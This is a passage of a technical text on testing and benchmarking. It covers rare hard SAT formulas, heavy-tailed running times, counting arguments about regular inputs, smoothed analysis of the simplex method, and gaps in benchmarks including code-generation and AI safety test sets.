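Gent and Walsh went back to the constant-probability model, which had a reputation for producing easy formulas. They replaced every clause with fewer than two literals, so that such clauses could not make a formula trivial. They generated 1,000 formulas with 100 variables at each of 30 ratios, from 0.2 to 6 clauses per variable.

Their solver was the Davis–Putnam procedure, an older method that guesses and backtracks but doesn't learn clauses or restart. They measured its work by counting branches, the points where a line of search ended in a contradiction or a solution.

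The median results supported the model's reputation. The highest median at any ratio was nine branches, and the median never exceeded two between ratios of 2.2 and 3.2. But at a ratio of 2.6, where 99.4% of the formulas were satisfiable, one formula took 9,471 branches. Gent and Walsh also tried a simplified solver that lacks a shortcut for variables that appear only negated or only un-negated. It needed 350,163,776 branches on this formula, which took about a week. That was considerably more branches than it needed for 1,000 formulas of the same size from the hard region of random 3-SAT combined.

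With a better rule for choosing guesses, the problem still appeared, but in larger formulas. Gent and Walsh used a rule that favours literals found in many short clauses, and tested 5,000 formulas of 250 variables at each ratio. The median never exceeded six branches, but one formula took 907,614. *The Hardest Random SAT Problems* (1994), a companion paper, reports similar results for three-colouring problems on random 40-vertex graphs, translated into SAT. The hardest problem took 2,905,011 branches and came from a group of sparse graphs that were usually easy. At the density where the median number of branches was highest, the hardest problem took 4,139.

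Gent and Walsh attribute these cases to what they call a constraint gap. In a formula with few clauses, guessing one variable's value forces the values of few others, so the solver can make many guesses before it meets a contradiction. Usually this does no harm, because there are many solutions. But if an early guess rules them all out, the solver has to search an entire deep tree before it can undo that guess.

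### What the median hides and why the mean is unstable

Random 3-SAT also produces such formulas, but much less often. Gent and Walsh ran the simplified solver on 100,000 formulas with 50 variables at each of two ratios, one in the easy region and one near the peak. The table gives the number of branches.

| Clauses per variable | Share satisfiable | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Worst case |
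|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 100% | 1 | 2.34 | 313 | 98,996 |
| 4.3 | 56.6% | 125 | 146 | 124 | 1,670 |

The worst formula in the easy region took nearly 60 times as many branches as the worst one near the peak. It was the only one of the 100,000 formulas in that region to need more than 1,000 branches, while 21 formulas near the peak did. If Gent and Walsh had stopped after 10,000 formulas, they would have had a 90% chance of missing it.

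The median hides the formula because it depends only on the middle of the sample. Almost half the formulas could take a thousand years each without changing it. Mitchell and colleagues reported only the median because they had noticed that a handful of very large values dominated the mean. That is reasonable for measuring how hard a typical formula is, but it leaves out the evidence that a tester looking for failures needs.

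The mean does reflect the formula, but is unstable. At a ratio of 2.6 with 150 variables, the mean over 1,000 formulas was 1,009 branches. One formula accounted for 981,018 of the roughly one million branches, and the mean of the other 999 was 28. Another sample of 1,000 might easily have given a mean of 28, or one in the tens of thousands. In the table, the worst formula contributes 0.99 to the mean of 2.34 and accounts for nearly all of the standard deviation of 313.

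Researchers call a distribution of running times *heavy-tailed* when the probability of exceeding a time T falls only as a power of T. Suppose this probability is 1/T for every T above 1. The median is then 2. About one run in 1,000 takes longer than 1,000, and each such run adds more than 1 to the mean of a sample of 1,000. The same is true if we replace 1,000 with a million. The true mean is infinite, so the sample mean never settles, and every tenfold increase in sample size typically raises it by about 2.3. A solver's true mean is finite, since a formula with N variables has only 2^N assignments to try, but a sample may have to be enormous before its mean comes close to the true one.

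Theorists had the same difficulty defining what it means for an algorithm to be fast on average. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) explains why the mean is a poor criterion. Suppose an algorithm takes n² steps on every n-bit input except one, on which it takes 2^n. For n = 30, the mean is about 901 steps. On a slower computer that squares every running time, the ordinary inputs take 810,000 steps, but the one slow input, out of about a billion, raises the mean to over a billion. The median avoids this problem, but by that measure an algorithm that takes exponential time on 30% of its inputs could still count as fast.

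The definition that theorists settled on, due to Leonid Levin, describes the whole tail. An algorithm is efficient on average if the probability that it takes more than T steps is at most

p(n) / T^ε

for some polynomial p and some positive number ε. Very slow inputs are acceptable as long as they become rarer as they become slower. Testers can follow the same principle by reporting high percentiles and the worst case, as Gent and Walsh did, though no sample can show the part of the tail that it failed to reach.

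### Relabelling the hard formula

Gent and Walsh then made new versions of the formula that had taken 350 million branches. They shuffled the clauses and the literals within each clause, renamed the variables, and swapped true and false for a random half of the variables. Each version was logically the same formula, written differently. The simplified solver found a solution on the first branch in more than half of the new versions, but its worst times were still very bad.

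The solver's first guess turned a satisfiable formula into an unsatisfiable one, and it spent all but one of its 350 million branches proving that the new formula had no solution. Yet this unsatisfiable formula had a short proof. When Gent and Walsh gave 500 relabelled versions of it to the full solver, the median was 1,497 branches, but 10% of versions took ten or fewer, and the minimum was two.

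So the slow run was largely bad luck, and trying several random orders reduces that risk. If more than half of the orders work immediately, the chance that ten attempts all fail is below 1 in 1,000. Retrying helps less as formulas grow. The unsatisfiable remainder of the hard 250-variable formula also had a two-branch proof, but only 7% of its relabelled versions took fewer than 1,000 branches. Ten attempts would find a fast version about half the time, and 100 attempts almost always would.

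Pigeonhole formulas are different, because every resolution proof of them is long, so no order of guesses can help. A tester can therefore check any slow instance by running relabelled copies of it. If most of the copies are fast, the original was slow because of an unlucky order of guesses, and if they are all slow, the cause is probably the formula's structure. Shuffling can also make easy formulas much slower to solve, as it did in the 2026 study of hardware formulas.

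### Counting the regular inputs

Gent and Walsh's formula turned up in a random sample, but pigeonhole formulas and sorted lists hardly ever will. Their rarity follows from a counting argument that applies to any *regular* input, meaning one that a short computer program can print.

1. Fix a programming language in which programs are strings of bits. A description of an instance is a program that prints the instance and stops. Each program prints at most one instance, so there can't be more describable instances than descriptions.
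2. There are 2^k strings of k bits. The number of strings shorter than n − c bits is therefore 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−c−1), which is 2^(n−c) − 1. Fewer than 2^(n−c) instances can have a description that short.
3. There are 2^n instances of n bits, and uniform sampling gives each of them a probability of 2^(−n). All the instances with a description shorter than n − c bits therefore have a combined probability of less than 2^(−c).
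4. If the failing inputs all have such descriptions, a random test hits one with a probability of less than 2^(−c).

Suppose a solver takes 1,000-bit inputs and fails only on those with a description of at most 200 bits. There are fewer than 2^201 such descriptions and 2^1000 possible inputs, so the fraction that fail is below 2^(−799), or about 3 × 10^(−241). Running a billion random tests a second since the Big Bang would give about a 1 in 10^214 chance of finding a failure.

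Changing the programming language makes little difference. Adding an interpreter turns a program in one language into a program in another, and the interpreter's length in bits is the same for every instance.

Shuffling the names of a regular formula's variables removes its short description but may leave it just as hard. The formula for 11 pigeons and 10 holes has 110 variables, and writing down a random renaming of them takes about 592 bits. Even so, all the renamed copies together are a negligible share of possible formulas. The formula includes 550 two-variable clauses, and there are about 10^1136 ways to choose 550 different two-variable clauses from 110 variables. At most 10^212 of these choices are the pigeonhole clauses under some renaming, even if the renaming may also swap true and false, so the probability of drawing one at random is below 10^(−900).

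The argument also covers inputs that look irregular, because a description only has to be shorter than the instance itself. The graphs that Neuen and Schweitzer built to defeat isomorphism solvers have random wiring, but each vertex has few neighbours. A uniformly random graph with 720 vertices takes 258,840 bits to describe, one for each pair of vertices. If each vertex has at most ten neighbours, the graph has at most 3,600 edges, which can be listed at 18 bits each in under 65,000 bits. Such graphs are so small a fraction of all graphs on 720 vertices that uniform sampling will in practice never produce one.

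A program can get an almost perfect test score on a problem that no program can solve. *Frequency of Correctness versus Average Polynomial Time and Generalized Juntas* (Erdélyi, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2008) describes a problem in which the answer is "no" for every string that contains a 1. For a string of zeros, the answer depends on whether a particular program ever stops, which no algorithm can decide in general. A program that answers "no" whenever the string contains a 1, and "don't know" otherwise, is right on all but one of the 2^n strings of length n.

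### A distribution that makes the average as bad as the worst

Uniform sampling rarely produces regular inputs because it gives every instance the same probability. Theorists have studied the *universal distribution*, which favours regular inputs as strongly as possible. Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest description of an instance x, in a format where no description is the beginning of another. The universal distribution gives x a probability of 2^(−K(x)), adjusted slightly so that the probabilities add up to 1. A 1,000-bit instance with a 200-bit description then has a probability of about 2^(−200), which is 2^800 times its probability under uniform sampling.

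Under this distribution, an algorithm that does well on average must also do well in the worst case. Levin proved this first, and Bogdanov and Trevisan present a later proof by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi. Their version concerns a yes-or-no problem that some program can solve, however slowly. Suppose the inputs of length n that a polynomial-time algorithm gets wrong have a total probability of at most 1/n³ under the universal distribution. Then the problem has a polynomial-time algorithm that is right on every input.

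The proof uses the algorithm's own mistakes. Suppose that A is wrong on at least one input of length n, and let x be the first such input in alphabetical order. The phrase "the first input of length n on which A is wrong" is already a description of x. A program can follow it by going through the inputs in order and comparing A's answers with those of the slow but correct program. It may take a very long time, but only the length of the description matters. The only part that changes with n is the number n itself, which takes about log n + 2 log log n bits to write in the required format. The probability of x is therefore at least a constant times

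1 / (n × (log n)²).

For large n this is more than 1/n³. At n = 1,000, ignoring the constant, the two probabilities are about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The larger probability contradicts the assumption that A's mistakes have a total probability of at most 1/n³, so A can make mistakes at only finitely many lengths, and a programmer can put the correct answers for those in a table. The same reasoning covers slow runs if the tester stops the algorithm after a polynomial number of steps and counts a missing answer as a mistake.

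The first failing input is therefore always easy to describe, provided that the description may refer to the algorithm that fails. This explains why the universal distribution catches every such failure, and also why it is no use as a test generator. No program can compute K(x) for every x, and the method in the proof requires running the algorithm on every earlier input to find the one that fails.

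### Where the counting argument stops

The first three steps of the argument are arithmetic, but the fourth assumes that the failing inputs are regular, and some are not. *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016) restates the result that, over a certain range of clause-to-variable ratios, almost every large unsatisfiable formula from random 3-SAT has only exponentially long resolution proofs. Clause-learning solvers therefore fail on these formulas once the formulas are large enough. These formulas have no short description, and a random test finds them immediately because they make up most of the distribution.

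Gent and Walsh's formula is an intermediate case because it was rare but not regular. It came from a random generator, and Gent and Walsh found nothing obvious to distinguish it from its neighbours, such as unusual clause lengths or unusually frequent variables. Larger samples are therefore a sensible way to look for similar formulas, but they are of no use for finding pigeonhole formulas.

Regular inputs also aren't necessarily difficult. Most solvers immediately handle a list of a thousand zeros or a formula that repeats one clause, though both are extremely regular. We can conclude from this argument that uniform tests leave regular inputs almost entirely unexamined, but we can't estimate how many of them a solver fails on.

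People and programs produce the inputs that arrive in real use, so sorted lists, repeated values and copied circuit blocks are far more common than under uniform sampling. But their frequencies depend on the application, not on the length of the shortest program that prints them, as in the universal distribution. A tester therefore has to study the application to learn which regular inputs to expect. Bogdanov and Trevisan mention the argument that an efficient program should be able to sample from any distribution found in nature, which may not be possible for the universal distribution. When they wrote, it was still an open question whether hard problems must also be hard on average under some distribution that can be sampled efficiently, and they describe results that rule out several ways of proving that they must.

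### Smoothed analysis and the Klee–Minty cube

The simplex method is fast in practice, though it can take exponential time in the worst case. It solves linear programs, whose constraints define a solid with flat faces. If a best value exists, it occurs at a corner. The method moves along the edges from corner to corner, improving the value each time, and a *pivot rule* chooses which edge to follow.

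Klee and Minty's bad examples are slightly squashed cubes. With three variables, one version asks for the largest possible z when

0 ≤ x ≤ 1,
0.1x ≤ y ≤ 1 − 0.1x,
0.1y ≤ z ≤ 1 − 0.1y.

This solid has eight corners, at heights z = 0, 0.01, 0.09, 0.1, 0.9, 0.91, 0.99 and 1. An edge joins each corner in this list to the next, so a badly chosen pivot rule can lead through all eight on the way up. An edge also joins the bottom corner directly to the top one, so a better choice would have reached the top in one step. The same construction with 50 variables has 2^50 corners, and the full walk takes about 10^15 steps. Researchers have found similar examples for almost every deterministic pivot rule.

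The long walk depends on tiny differences. In the 50-variable version, the first step raises the objective by 10^(−49), so an error of one part in a million in the constraints would completely change the lower part of the route. Spielman and Teng (2008), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, turned this observation into a general method, which they first presented in 2001. An adversary picks the worst possible instance x, and chance then adds a small random error to every number in it. If T is the running time and the instance has been scaled to size 1, the smoothed complexity is

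the maximum over x of the average over g of T(x + σg),

where g is a list of independent normally distributed errors and σ sets their size. With σ close to zero this is worst-case analysis. With σ so large that the errors swamp the instance, it becomes average-case analysis.

Spielman and Teng proved that a version of the simplex method has a smoothed running time polynomial in the size of the linear program and in 1/σ. Their bound was enormous, at around σ^(−30) × d^55 × n^86 for d variables and n constraints. Later researchers brought it down, and Bach and Huiberts (2025), in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, reached a bound on the number of steps proportional to

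σ^(−1/2) × d^(11/4) × (log n)^(7/4).

If the errors become 100 times smaller, the first factor becomes 10^60 times larger in Spielman and Teng's bound, 1,000 times larger in the best bound from 2023, and 10 times larger in the new bound.

The improvement comes from a random choice inside the algorithm. This version of the simplex method follows the outline of the solid's shadow on a plane defined by two directions, so it takes at most as many steps as the shadow has corners. Earlier analyses fixed both directions and relied on errors in the constraints to prevent a shadow with too many corners, whereas Bach and Huiberts pick one at random.

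They also constructed linear programs in which, even after the random errors are added, the length of the shortest route between some pairs of corners grows in proportion to σ^(−1/2), apart from a logarithmic factor. No pivot rule can take fewer steps than the shortest route, so the bound's dependence on the noise can't be improved much further. The bound may still greatly overstate how the number of steps depends on the number of variables, since in practice the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem.

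### Isolated bad inputs and thick regions

A smoothed bound limits the share of bad inputs near any given input. If the simplex method takes at most E steps on average over the random errors, then at most one noisy copy in k takes more than kE steps. This holds around every linear program, including the Klee–Minty cubes, so small errors almost always lead away from the bad inputs for this version of the method. Spielman and Teng note, however, that exponentially small errors leave the classic bad examples intact.

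Other bad inputs have neighbours that are nearly all bad as well. Suppose we add a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each number in the list 1, 2, 3, …, 1,000. Two neighbouring numbers change places only if their errors differ by more than 1, which is about seven standard deviations of the difference. Noise of this size doesn't help a user whose lists arrive sorted, because the list almost certainly stays in order and the toy quicksort still makes all 499,500 comparisons.

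Random sampling can miss even a thick region of failing inputs. Suppose that an input consists of 100 numbers between 0 and 1, and that a solver fails whenever every number is within 0.01 of a certain bad value, which lies between 0.01 and 0.99. Small errors around the centre of this region rarely move an input out of it, but a uniformly random input lands in it with a probability of only 0.02^100, or about 1 in 10^170. Spielman and Teng similarly point out that even very strong average-case results can't show that an algorithm does well in any particular small neighbourhood, because the neighbourhood contributes almost nothing to the average.

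A tester who finds a failure should therefore try small variations on the input that caused it. If the system handles most of them correctly, the failure may be too fragile to matter for noisy data, but if it fails on most of them, users with similar data will probably encounter the failure too.

### Inputs that arrive without noise

Spielman and Teng justify the random errors by arguing that most real-world problems come from inherently noisy data. This is plausible for measured quantities such as distances, demands and prices, but less so for the many numbers in a linear program that are exactly 0 or 1 because they record whether a variable takes part in a constraint. Normally distributed errors make all of those zeros nonzero, so the theorem describes linear programs unlike the ones people write.

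*Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (2025) responds to weaknesses of this approach by modelling the software as well as the data. High-quality implementations of the simplex method rescale their inputs and tolerate tiny violations of the constraints. The paper proves that the method runs in polynomial time under assumptions based on these and other features. The protection against slow runs comes partly from the solver, which may return a very slightly wrong answer.

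SAT solvers can't approximate, since an assignment either satisfies a formula or doesn't. Formulas also have no low-order digits to disturb. Theorists study a discrete kind of noise, which randomly flips each bit of an adversary's input with some probability, but for a formula this changes the question. In the example with 11 pigeons and 10 holes, deleting the one clause that requires the last pigeon to have a hole lets the other ten fit, which changes the correct answer from "no" to "yes". An engineer who wants to know whether a particular circuit is safe can't use an answer about a slightly different circuit.

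The same inputs also tend to recur. Suppose a build system generates the same verification formula every night. If a deterministic solver times out on it tonight, it will time out again tomorrow on the same machine with the same time limit, no matter how many similar formulas are easy.

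## How benchmarks leave parts of the input space untested

Benchmarks contain many of the regular inputs that random sampling almost never produces, because people build benchmarks from problems they care about. But the makers of a benchmark choose where to look and discard some of what they find, so the result isn't a random sample of regular inputs. It lacks the inputs they overlooked or discarded, and those gaps remain when other people reuse the benchmark for years.

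Running a benchmark more times does not test the inputs it leaves out. A sorting benchmark with no sorted lists will never test a program on one, no matter how many people run it or on how many programs. Adding random tests, in contrast, makes it less likely that all of them miss a failure region.

### A search task that a one-line program could pass

*Can Large Language Models Write Parallel Code?* (2024) introduced ParEval, a benchmark that tests how well language models write programs. It has 420 tasks: 60 problems, each in seven versions for different ways of running the code. The tests run each program on generated inputs and compare its output with that of a reference program. One problem asks for a function that reports whether a target value is in a list.

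*Lessons Learned* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) adapted ParEval to measure how much models can speed up existing code, which requires long lists. It reports that the test generator drew values from a narrow range. Suppose the task is to check whether a list contains a target value, and both the target and the list values are drawn from 1 to 100. A random list of ten values lacks the target about 90% of the time, but a list of 1,000 values lacks it with probability 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. Long random lists would therefore almost never test the case where the right answer is "false", and a function that always returned "true" without looking at the list would almost certainly pass.

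The graph problems had the same fault. In these, a program must find the number of separate pieces in a graph, the size of the largest piece, or the length of the shortest path between two vertices. The generator joined each pair of vertices with a fixed probability. If that probability is 0.1 and the graph has 1,000 vertices, the expected number of vertices with no neighbours is 1,000 × 0.9^999, or about 2 × 10^(−43). Such a graph is almost always in one piece, so a program that always answers "one piece" would pass. Liu and colleagues now pick the number of edges at random, up to a limit, and then pick the ends of each edge, so the number of pieces varies widely. They also repaired several reference programs that gave wrong answers.

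Benchmark makers can easily check for this fault by submitting a few trivial programs, such as one that always answers "true". If one of them passes, the tests are missing a whole class of inputs.

### Collections inherited from other projects

Collecting instances is slow, so researchers often reuse a set that somebody else built for another purpose. In *Comparative algorithm performance evaluation and prediction for the maximum clique problem*, Sharman and Hassini (2025) compared five solvers on 6,138 graphs. Each solver had to find a graph's maximum clique, the largest set of vertices that are all joined to one another. The graphs came from three existing datasets, chosen because researchers commonly use them to test graph neural networks on this problem. One dataset, COLLAB, supplied 81% of the graphs.

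The median graph in this collection has only 47 vertices, and no solver took longer than 7.4 seconds on any of the 6,138 graphs. The same solvers reach a time limit of 1,800 seconds on some graphs in older collections, so someone who knew only this collection would wrongly think that maximum clique is an easy problem.

Benchmarks can also inherit faults from how their data was collected. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, was behind much of the progress in image recognition during the 2010s. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras et al. (2020) found that noise in the collection process caused systematic differences between the benchmark and the real task it represents.

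Reusing a benchmark makes its gaps matter more, because developers improve their systems on the items it scores. Bartz-Beielstein, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking in Optimization*, warn that competitions can produce algorithms overfitted to the competition's problems, though they also credit competitions with encouraging new ideas. They advise researchers to limit their claims to the instances they tested. A competition's rules, like its choice of instances, can influence what developers build. For example, the SAT competition's proof requirement discouraged developers from adding Gaussian elimination.

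### Items chosen to separate current systems

Items that every system gets right, or that every system gets wrong, don't help anyone compare systems, so a benchmark maker who wants clear differences has a reason to drop them.

Suppose a benchmark maker tests five systems on 1,000 candidate questions. All five answer 700 correctly and all five fail on 50, so the maker keeps only the 250 on which the systems differ. The 50 discarded failures may well belong to a failure region that all current systems share, which the benchmark will never reveal. The 700 easy questions would have shown whether a later version had got worse at something basic. Discarding questions also changes what the scores mean. A system that answers 150 of the remaining 250 correctly scores 60%, although it answered 85% of the original 1,000 correctly.

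Dawar and Khan kept only the parity systems that were much harder to solve without Gaussian elimination, and built their graphs from those. This made sense because they wanted hard graphs, but the resulting collection can't show how solvers perform on graphs that are hard for other reasons.

The systems under test sometimes limit what a benchmark can include. SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, has a Chinese subset of 2,100 questions. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reports that SafetyBench's developers removed questions containing highly sensitive keywords and cut each of seven categories to 300 questions to accommodate the content filters and rate limits of commercial AI services. The most sensitive questions are among those a safety tester would most want to ask.

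### How an average hides a weak subgroup

Even when a benchmark includes a failure region, a single overall score can hide it. Suppose an image classifier is right on 9,900 of 10,000 test images, which is 99%. The test includes 100 images from one subgroup, and the classifier gets only 40 of them right. It therefore makes 60 of its 100 mistakes on 1% of the images, and its accuracy on all the others is 99.6%. In a hospital where 30% of patients belong to the subgroup, its accuracy would be

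0.7 × 99.6% + 0.3 × 40% ≈ 82%.

A model can score 99% overall with only 40% accuracy on a subgroup if that subgroup makes up at most one-sixtieth of the test. A larger subgroup would bring the overall score below 99% even if the model made no mistakes elsewhere.

Reporting accuracy separately for each subgroup solves the problem if the test has enough items from each. A test of 500 images with the same proportions would contain only five from the weak subgroup, and a classifier with 40% accuracy on that subgroup would get at least three of the five right about a third of the time. Testers also need to know that the subgroup exists, and the labels may not identify it.

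The name for this problem, *hidden stratification*, comes from medical imaging. In 2019 the radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined classifiers that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. The label "collapsed lung" covered both untreated patients and patients who already had a chest tube to drain the air. Most of the positive images showed a tube, and the classifiers did much better on those than on images of untreated patients, who still need a diagnosis. The labels didn't record the tube, so the overall results didn't show the difference.

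*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) surveys similar shortcuts in other fields, such as relying on image backgrounds, rare words in text, or demographic attributes like gender. A shortcut works for most of the training data and fails for the people or objects that don't fit the pattern.

Researchers have since developed methods for finding weak subgroups without specifying them in advance. In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022), a second program learns to separate the images a classifier gets right from those it gets wrong. It uses numerical descriptions that place similar images close together. Researchers can match these descriptions with captions to put the difference into words. One experiment used a dataset of faces in which the researchers had deliberately strengthened a misleading link between gender and age. Old women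 and young men, the difficult groups, made up 33% of the dataset but 89% of the images that the method flagged as likely mistakes.

That test had a known answer, and a real failure may follow a less regular pattern. The method also learns from mistakes on images that somebody has collected and labelled. If a benchmark has no X-rays of untreated patients, the method has no mistakes on them to learn from.

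### Mapping the instances in a benchmark

To find what a collection is missing, researchers need a way to describe inputs outside it. *Instance space analysis*, developed by the mathematician Kate Smith-Miles and colleagues, does this by drawing a map of the instances. Sharman and Hassini's maximum-clique study is an example.

1. Compute features of every instance. Sharman and Hassini computed 35 for each graph, such as the number of edges, the density, and typical distances between vertices.
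2. Run the solvers and select the features that predict their performance. The study required a correlation of at least 0.8 with performance and used clustering to avoid keeping several features that measure much the same thing. Five features remained. Neither of the two designed specifically for cliques was among them.
3. Project the selected features onto two dimensions. Each instance gets two coordinates, both of them weighted sums of its features. The software chooses the weights so that features and performance change as steadily as possible across the map.
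4. Mark the region where each solver performs well, called its *footprint*. Nikolikj, Doerr and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithm Instance Footprint*, explain that researchers describe these regions by their size, their density and their purity. Density reflects how closely instances fill the region, and purity how consistently the solver does well there.
5. Estimate the outer boundary of the map and look for empty areas inside it. Sharman and Hassini found few graphs in the lower part of theirs, even though they had used well-known datasets.

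A benchmark may leave an area empty because no instance can have that combination of features. For example, a graph can't have many edges and a low density unless it also has many vertices. Researchers can test whether an area can be filled by trying to evolve new instances with the missing combination.

### How harder graphs changed the ranking

A solver called MOMC came first on 74.7% of the 6,138 graphs. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, came first on 13.8%, and CliSAT on 11%. These three are exact solvers, which will find the largest clique if they have enough time. FastWClq, which searches quickly without that guarantee, came first on only 23 graphs, and a neural network called HGS did not come first on any.

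The percentages describe this collection rather than graphs in general. Four-fifths of the graphs come from COLLAB, so a solver that suits COLLAB is likely to look like the best solver overall.

Sharman and Hassini then ran the solvers on 34 hard graphs from two older collections, DIMACS and BHOSLIB. The median hard graph has 945 vertices, 20 times as many as before, and most of the hard graphs fall in a separate part of the map. FastWClq came first on at least 20 of the 34, and MOMC on no more than six.

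Part of the reversal comes from how the study defines "first". It takes each solver's time as a fraction of the slowest solver's time and its clique size as a fraction of the largest found, then divides the time by the size. The lowest score wins. On one graph with 945 vertices, HGS won by finding a clique of 32 vertices in 42 seconds, although another solver had found one of 45, so 32 was the wrong answer for the largest clique. If the solver that found 45 had used the full 1,800 seconds, it would have scored 1 and HGS about 0.03. About half of FastWClq's wins on the hard graphs also came with a smaller clique than another solver found. Sharman and Hassini suggest that a future measure could require a minimum clique size, such as 80% of the largest found, which would have ruled out the clique of 32.

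They also trained a program on the small graphs to predict the best solver for each of the 34 hard ones. They report 30 correct predictions, but the predicted and actual winners in their results table differ for at least seven graphs, so at most 27 were correct. That is still a good result for graphs so different from the training set, and it suggests that the map captures something useful about the solvers.

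### Similar features and different running times

*Graph Instance Landscapes* (Gholami Shiri, Krminac and colleagues, June 2026) supports the use of such maps to find gaps but casts doubt on whether nearby instances behave alike. The study tested the problem of finding the shortest path between two points in a network on three families of graphs. In the random graphs, every pair of vertices has the same chance of an edge. In the geometric graphs, vertices are points in a square, with an edge between any two that are close together. The third family consisted of 35 real road networks.

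They described each graph by 17 quickly computed features and clustered graphs with similar features. When they analysed all three families together, the families formed separate groups with almost no overlap. So a route planner tested on thousands of random graphs has not been tested on anything that resembles a road network, at least by these features.

They then took pairs of graph types that always landed in the same cluster and tested whether the running times of four shortest-path solvers differed between the two types. Of the 48 comparisons they report, 40 showed a statistically significant difference. They conclude that similar features do not imply similar performance.

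The count overstates the evidence for this. One cluster contained random graphs with 500, 1,000 and 2,000 vertices, all with half of the possible edges. The largest have about 16 times as many edges as the smallest, so solvers unsurprisingly take longer on them. In this case the clusters were too coarse to separate large graphs from small ones. Gholami Shiri and colleagues acknowledge that their features may miss effects of scale, as well as details such as whether a network can be drawn without crossings. They also chose features that are quick to compute, whereas instance space analysis selects features that predict performance.

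The shuffled hardware-verification formulas are a clearer example. They took much longer to solve on average than the original formulas, but a map based on the standard measures of structure would put them at the same point as the originals.

Selecting features for their predictive value does not always solve this. Nikolikj and colleagues trained a model to predict how close an optimisation program would get to the best value on 24 kinds of mathematical function. On five of these, the program always reached its target, but the model's predictions were always off by more than 15%. They chose the 15% limit only as an illustration, but their approach marks where the features fail to explain the results. A tester can use a map to find instances that look unlike any in the benchmark, but should not assume that an area with many benchmark instances is safe.

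### Two safety benchmarks and ordinary chat

Text has no obvious equivalent of density or number of vertices, but researchers can measure how similar two prompts are. In July 2026, Kaur compared 9,089 real user queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations with two widely used safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, which contain harmful requests that a model should refuse.

Kaur measured the similarity between prompts in two ways. One compares their words, giving more weight to unusual words. The other uses a neural network to turn each prompt into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then compares the lists. On both measures, higher values mean greater similarity.

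| Comparison | By words | By meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark prompts with one another | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Benchmark prompts with user queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

Benchmark prompts are more than three times as similar to one another as to ordinary queries. Kaur concludes that the two benchmarks sample a narrow and partly redundant set of possible attacks.

Some gap was inevitable, because items collected on a single theme will resemble each other more than they resemble general conversation. The benchmarks may also overlap less than the word "redundant" implies, since Kaur found that on two further measures they are about as far from each other as they are from the user queries.

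Kaur notes that the user queries in the comparison represent ordinary use, but a deployed model also receives deliberate attacks, some in other languages, in code or disguised as role-play. A safety benchmark could be far from ordinary chat and still be close to real attacks, as its designers intend. Testing that would require a large public collection of real attacks. Kaur knows of none and considers building one a higher priority than enlarging the current benchmarks. Kaur also calculates how much evidence a clean benchmark result can provide about rare harms, a separate question from whether the benchmark contains the right prompts.

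### Why rankings can survive when scores do not

Despite these faults, researchers have advanced machine learning for decades by competing on benchmarks. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt tries to explain why in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Hardt accepts the usual criticisms, including that benchmark scores give a skewed picture of what models can do. He argues, however, that "model rankings replicate to a surprising degree" even where scores do not. If one model beats another on a good benchmark, it will probably beat it on other datasets too.

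The best evidence comes from image classification. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built new test sets by following the original collection process. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the version that matched the original selection most closely, but models that did better on the old test generally did better on the new one. On an easier version, none of the top 13 models moved by more than one place in the ranking.

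*ImageNot* (2024) introduced a dataset intended to be unlike ImageNet. The researchers chose 1,000 categories, avoiding nouns close to ImageNet's, and selected 1,000 images for each from a huge web collection. They used only the captions to select images, so that no program trained on ImageNet could influence the choice. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs from scratch on the new data, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

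In these experiments, researchers retrained each design on the new dataset, so the results show that a better design for one kind of photograph is usually better for another. They don't show that a trained classifier will keep its advantage on inputs unlike its training data. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that when the training data contained a misleading shortcut, the relationship between accuracy on the main group in a dataset and accuracy on another group was a moon-shaped curve rather than a straight line. An extra point of accuracy on the main group therefore didn't bring a fixed gain on the other.

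Solver rankings are even less stable. FastWClq went from near the bottom to the top when the graphs changed, and the order of graph isomorphism solvers can reverse completely from one graph family to the next.

Hardt does not extend the defence to today's language model benchmarks. Developers train these models on different and often undisclosed data, so one model may have had much more training on the test task than another. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) reports that rankings contradict one another even among benchmarks meant to measure similar skills. The paper proposes training every model on the same examples of a task before testing it, which makes the rankings agree much more closely. This suits someone choosing a model to adapt for a particular job, but it changes the models, so it doesn't show how they behave as released.

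When a benchmark combines many tasks, adding weaker models can also reverse the order of two models that haven't changed, a problem Hardt compares to the paradoxes of voting. Suppose a benchmark ranks models by their average position over three tasks. Model A beats model B on two tasks and loses on the third, so A's positions are 1, 1 and 2, B's are 2, 2 and 1, and A leads. Two weaker models are then added, which lose to both A and B on the first two tasks but come between them on the third. A's positions become 1, 1 and 4, while B's stay the same, so B now leads.

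Hardt believes AI benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed, according to *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (Quanta Magazine, October 2026).

The defence therefore works best for researchers who want to know which training method is best and can retrain each one on new data. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) notes that the field mostly uses benchmarks for such comparisons, since researchers justify a new method largely by beating the previous best result.

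An overall benchmark ranking is of limited help to someone choosing a system for a specific job. When Liu and colleagues tested five language models from 2024 on their version of ParEval, GPT-4o came first overall and the much smaller Qwen7B came last. But on geometry problems, Qwen7B made programs run about eight times as fast on average, compared with three times for GPT-4o, and would have been the best choice of the five for speeding up geometry programs.

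Even a stable ranking cannot show that a benchmark is complete. If every solver in a competition fails on pigeonhole formulas, adding those formulas reduces every solver's share of solved formulas by the same proportion and leaves the order unchanged.

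## Structured failures in language models and game-playing systems

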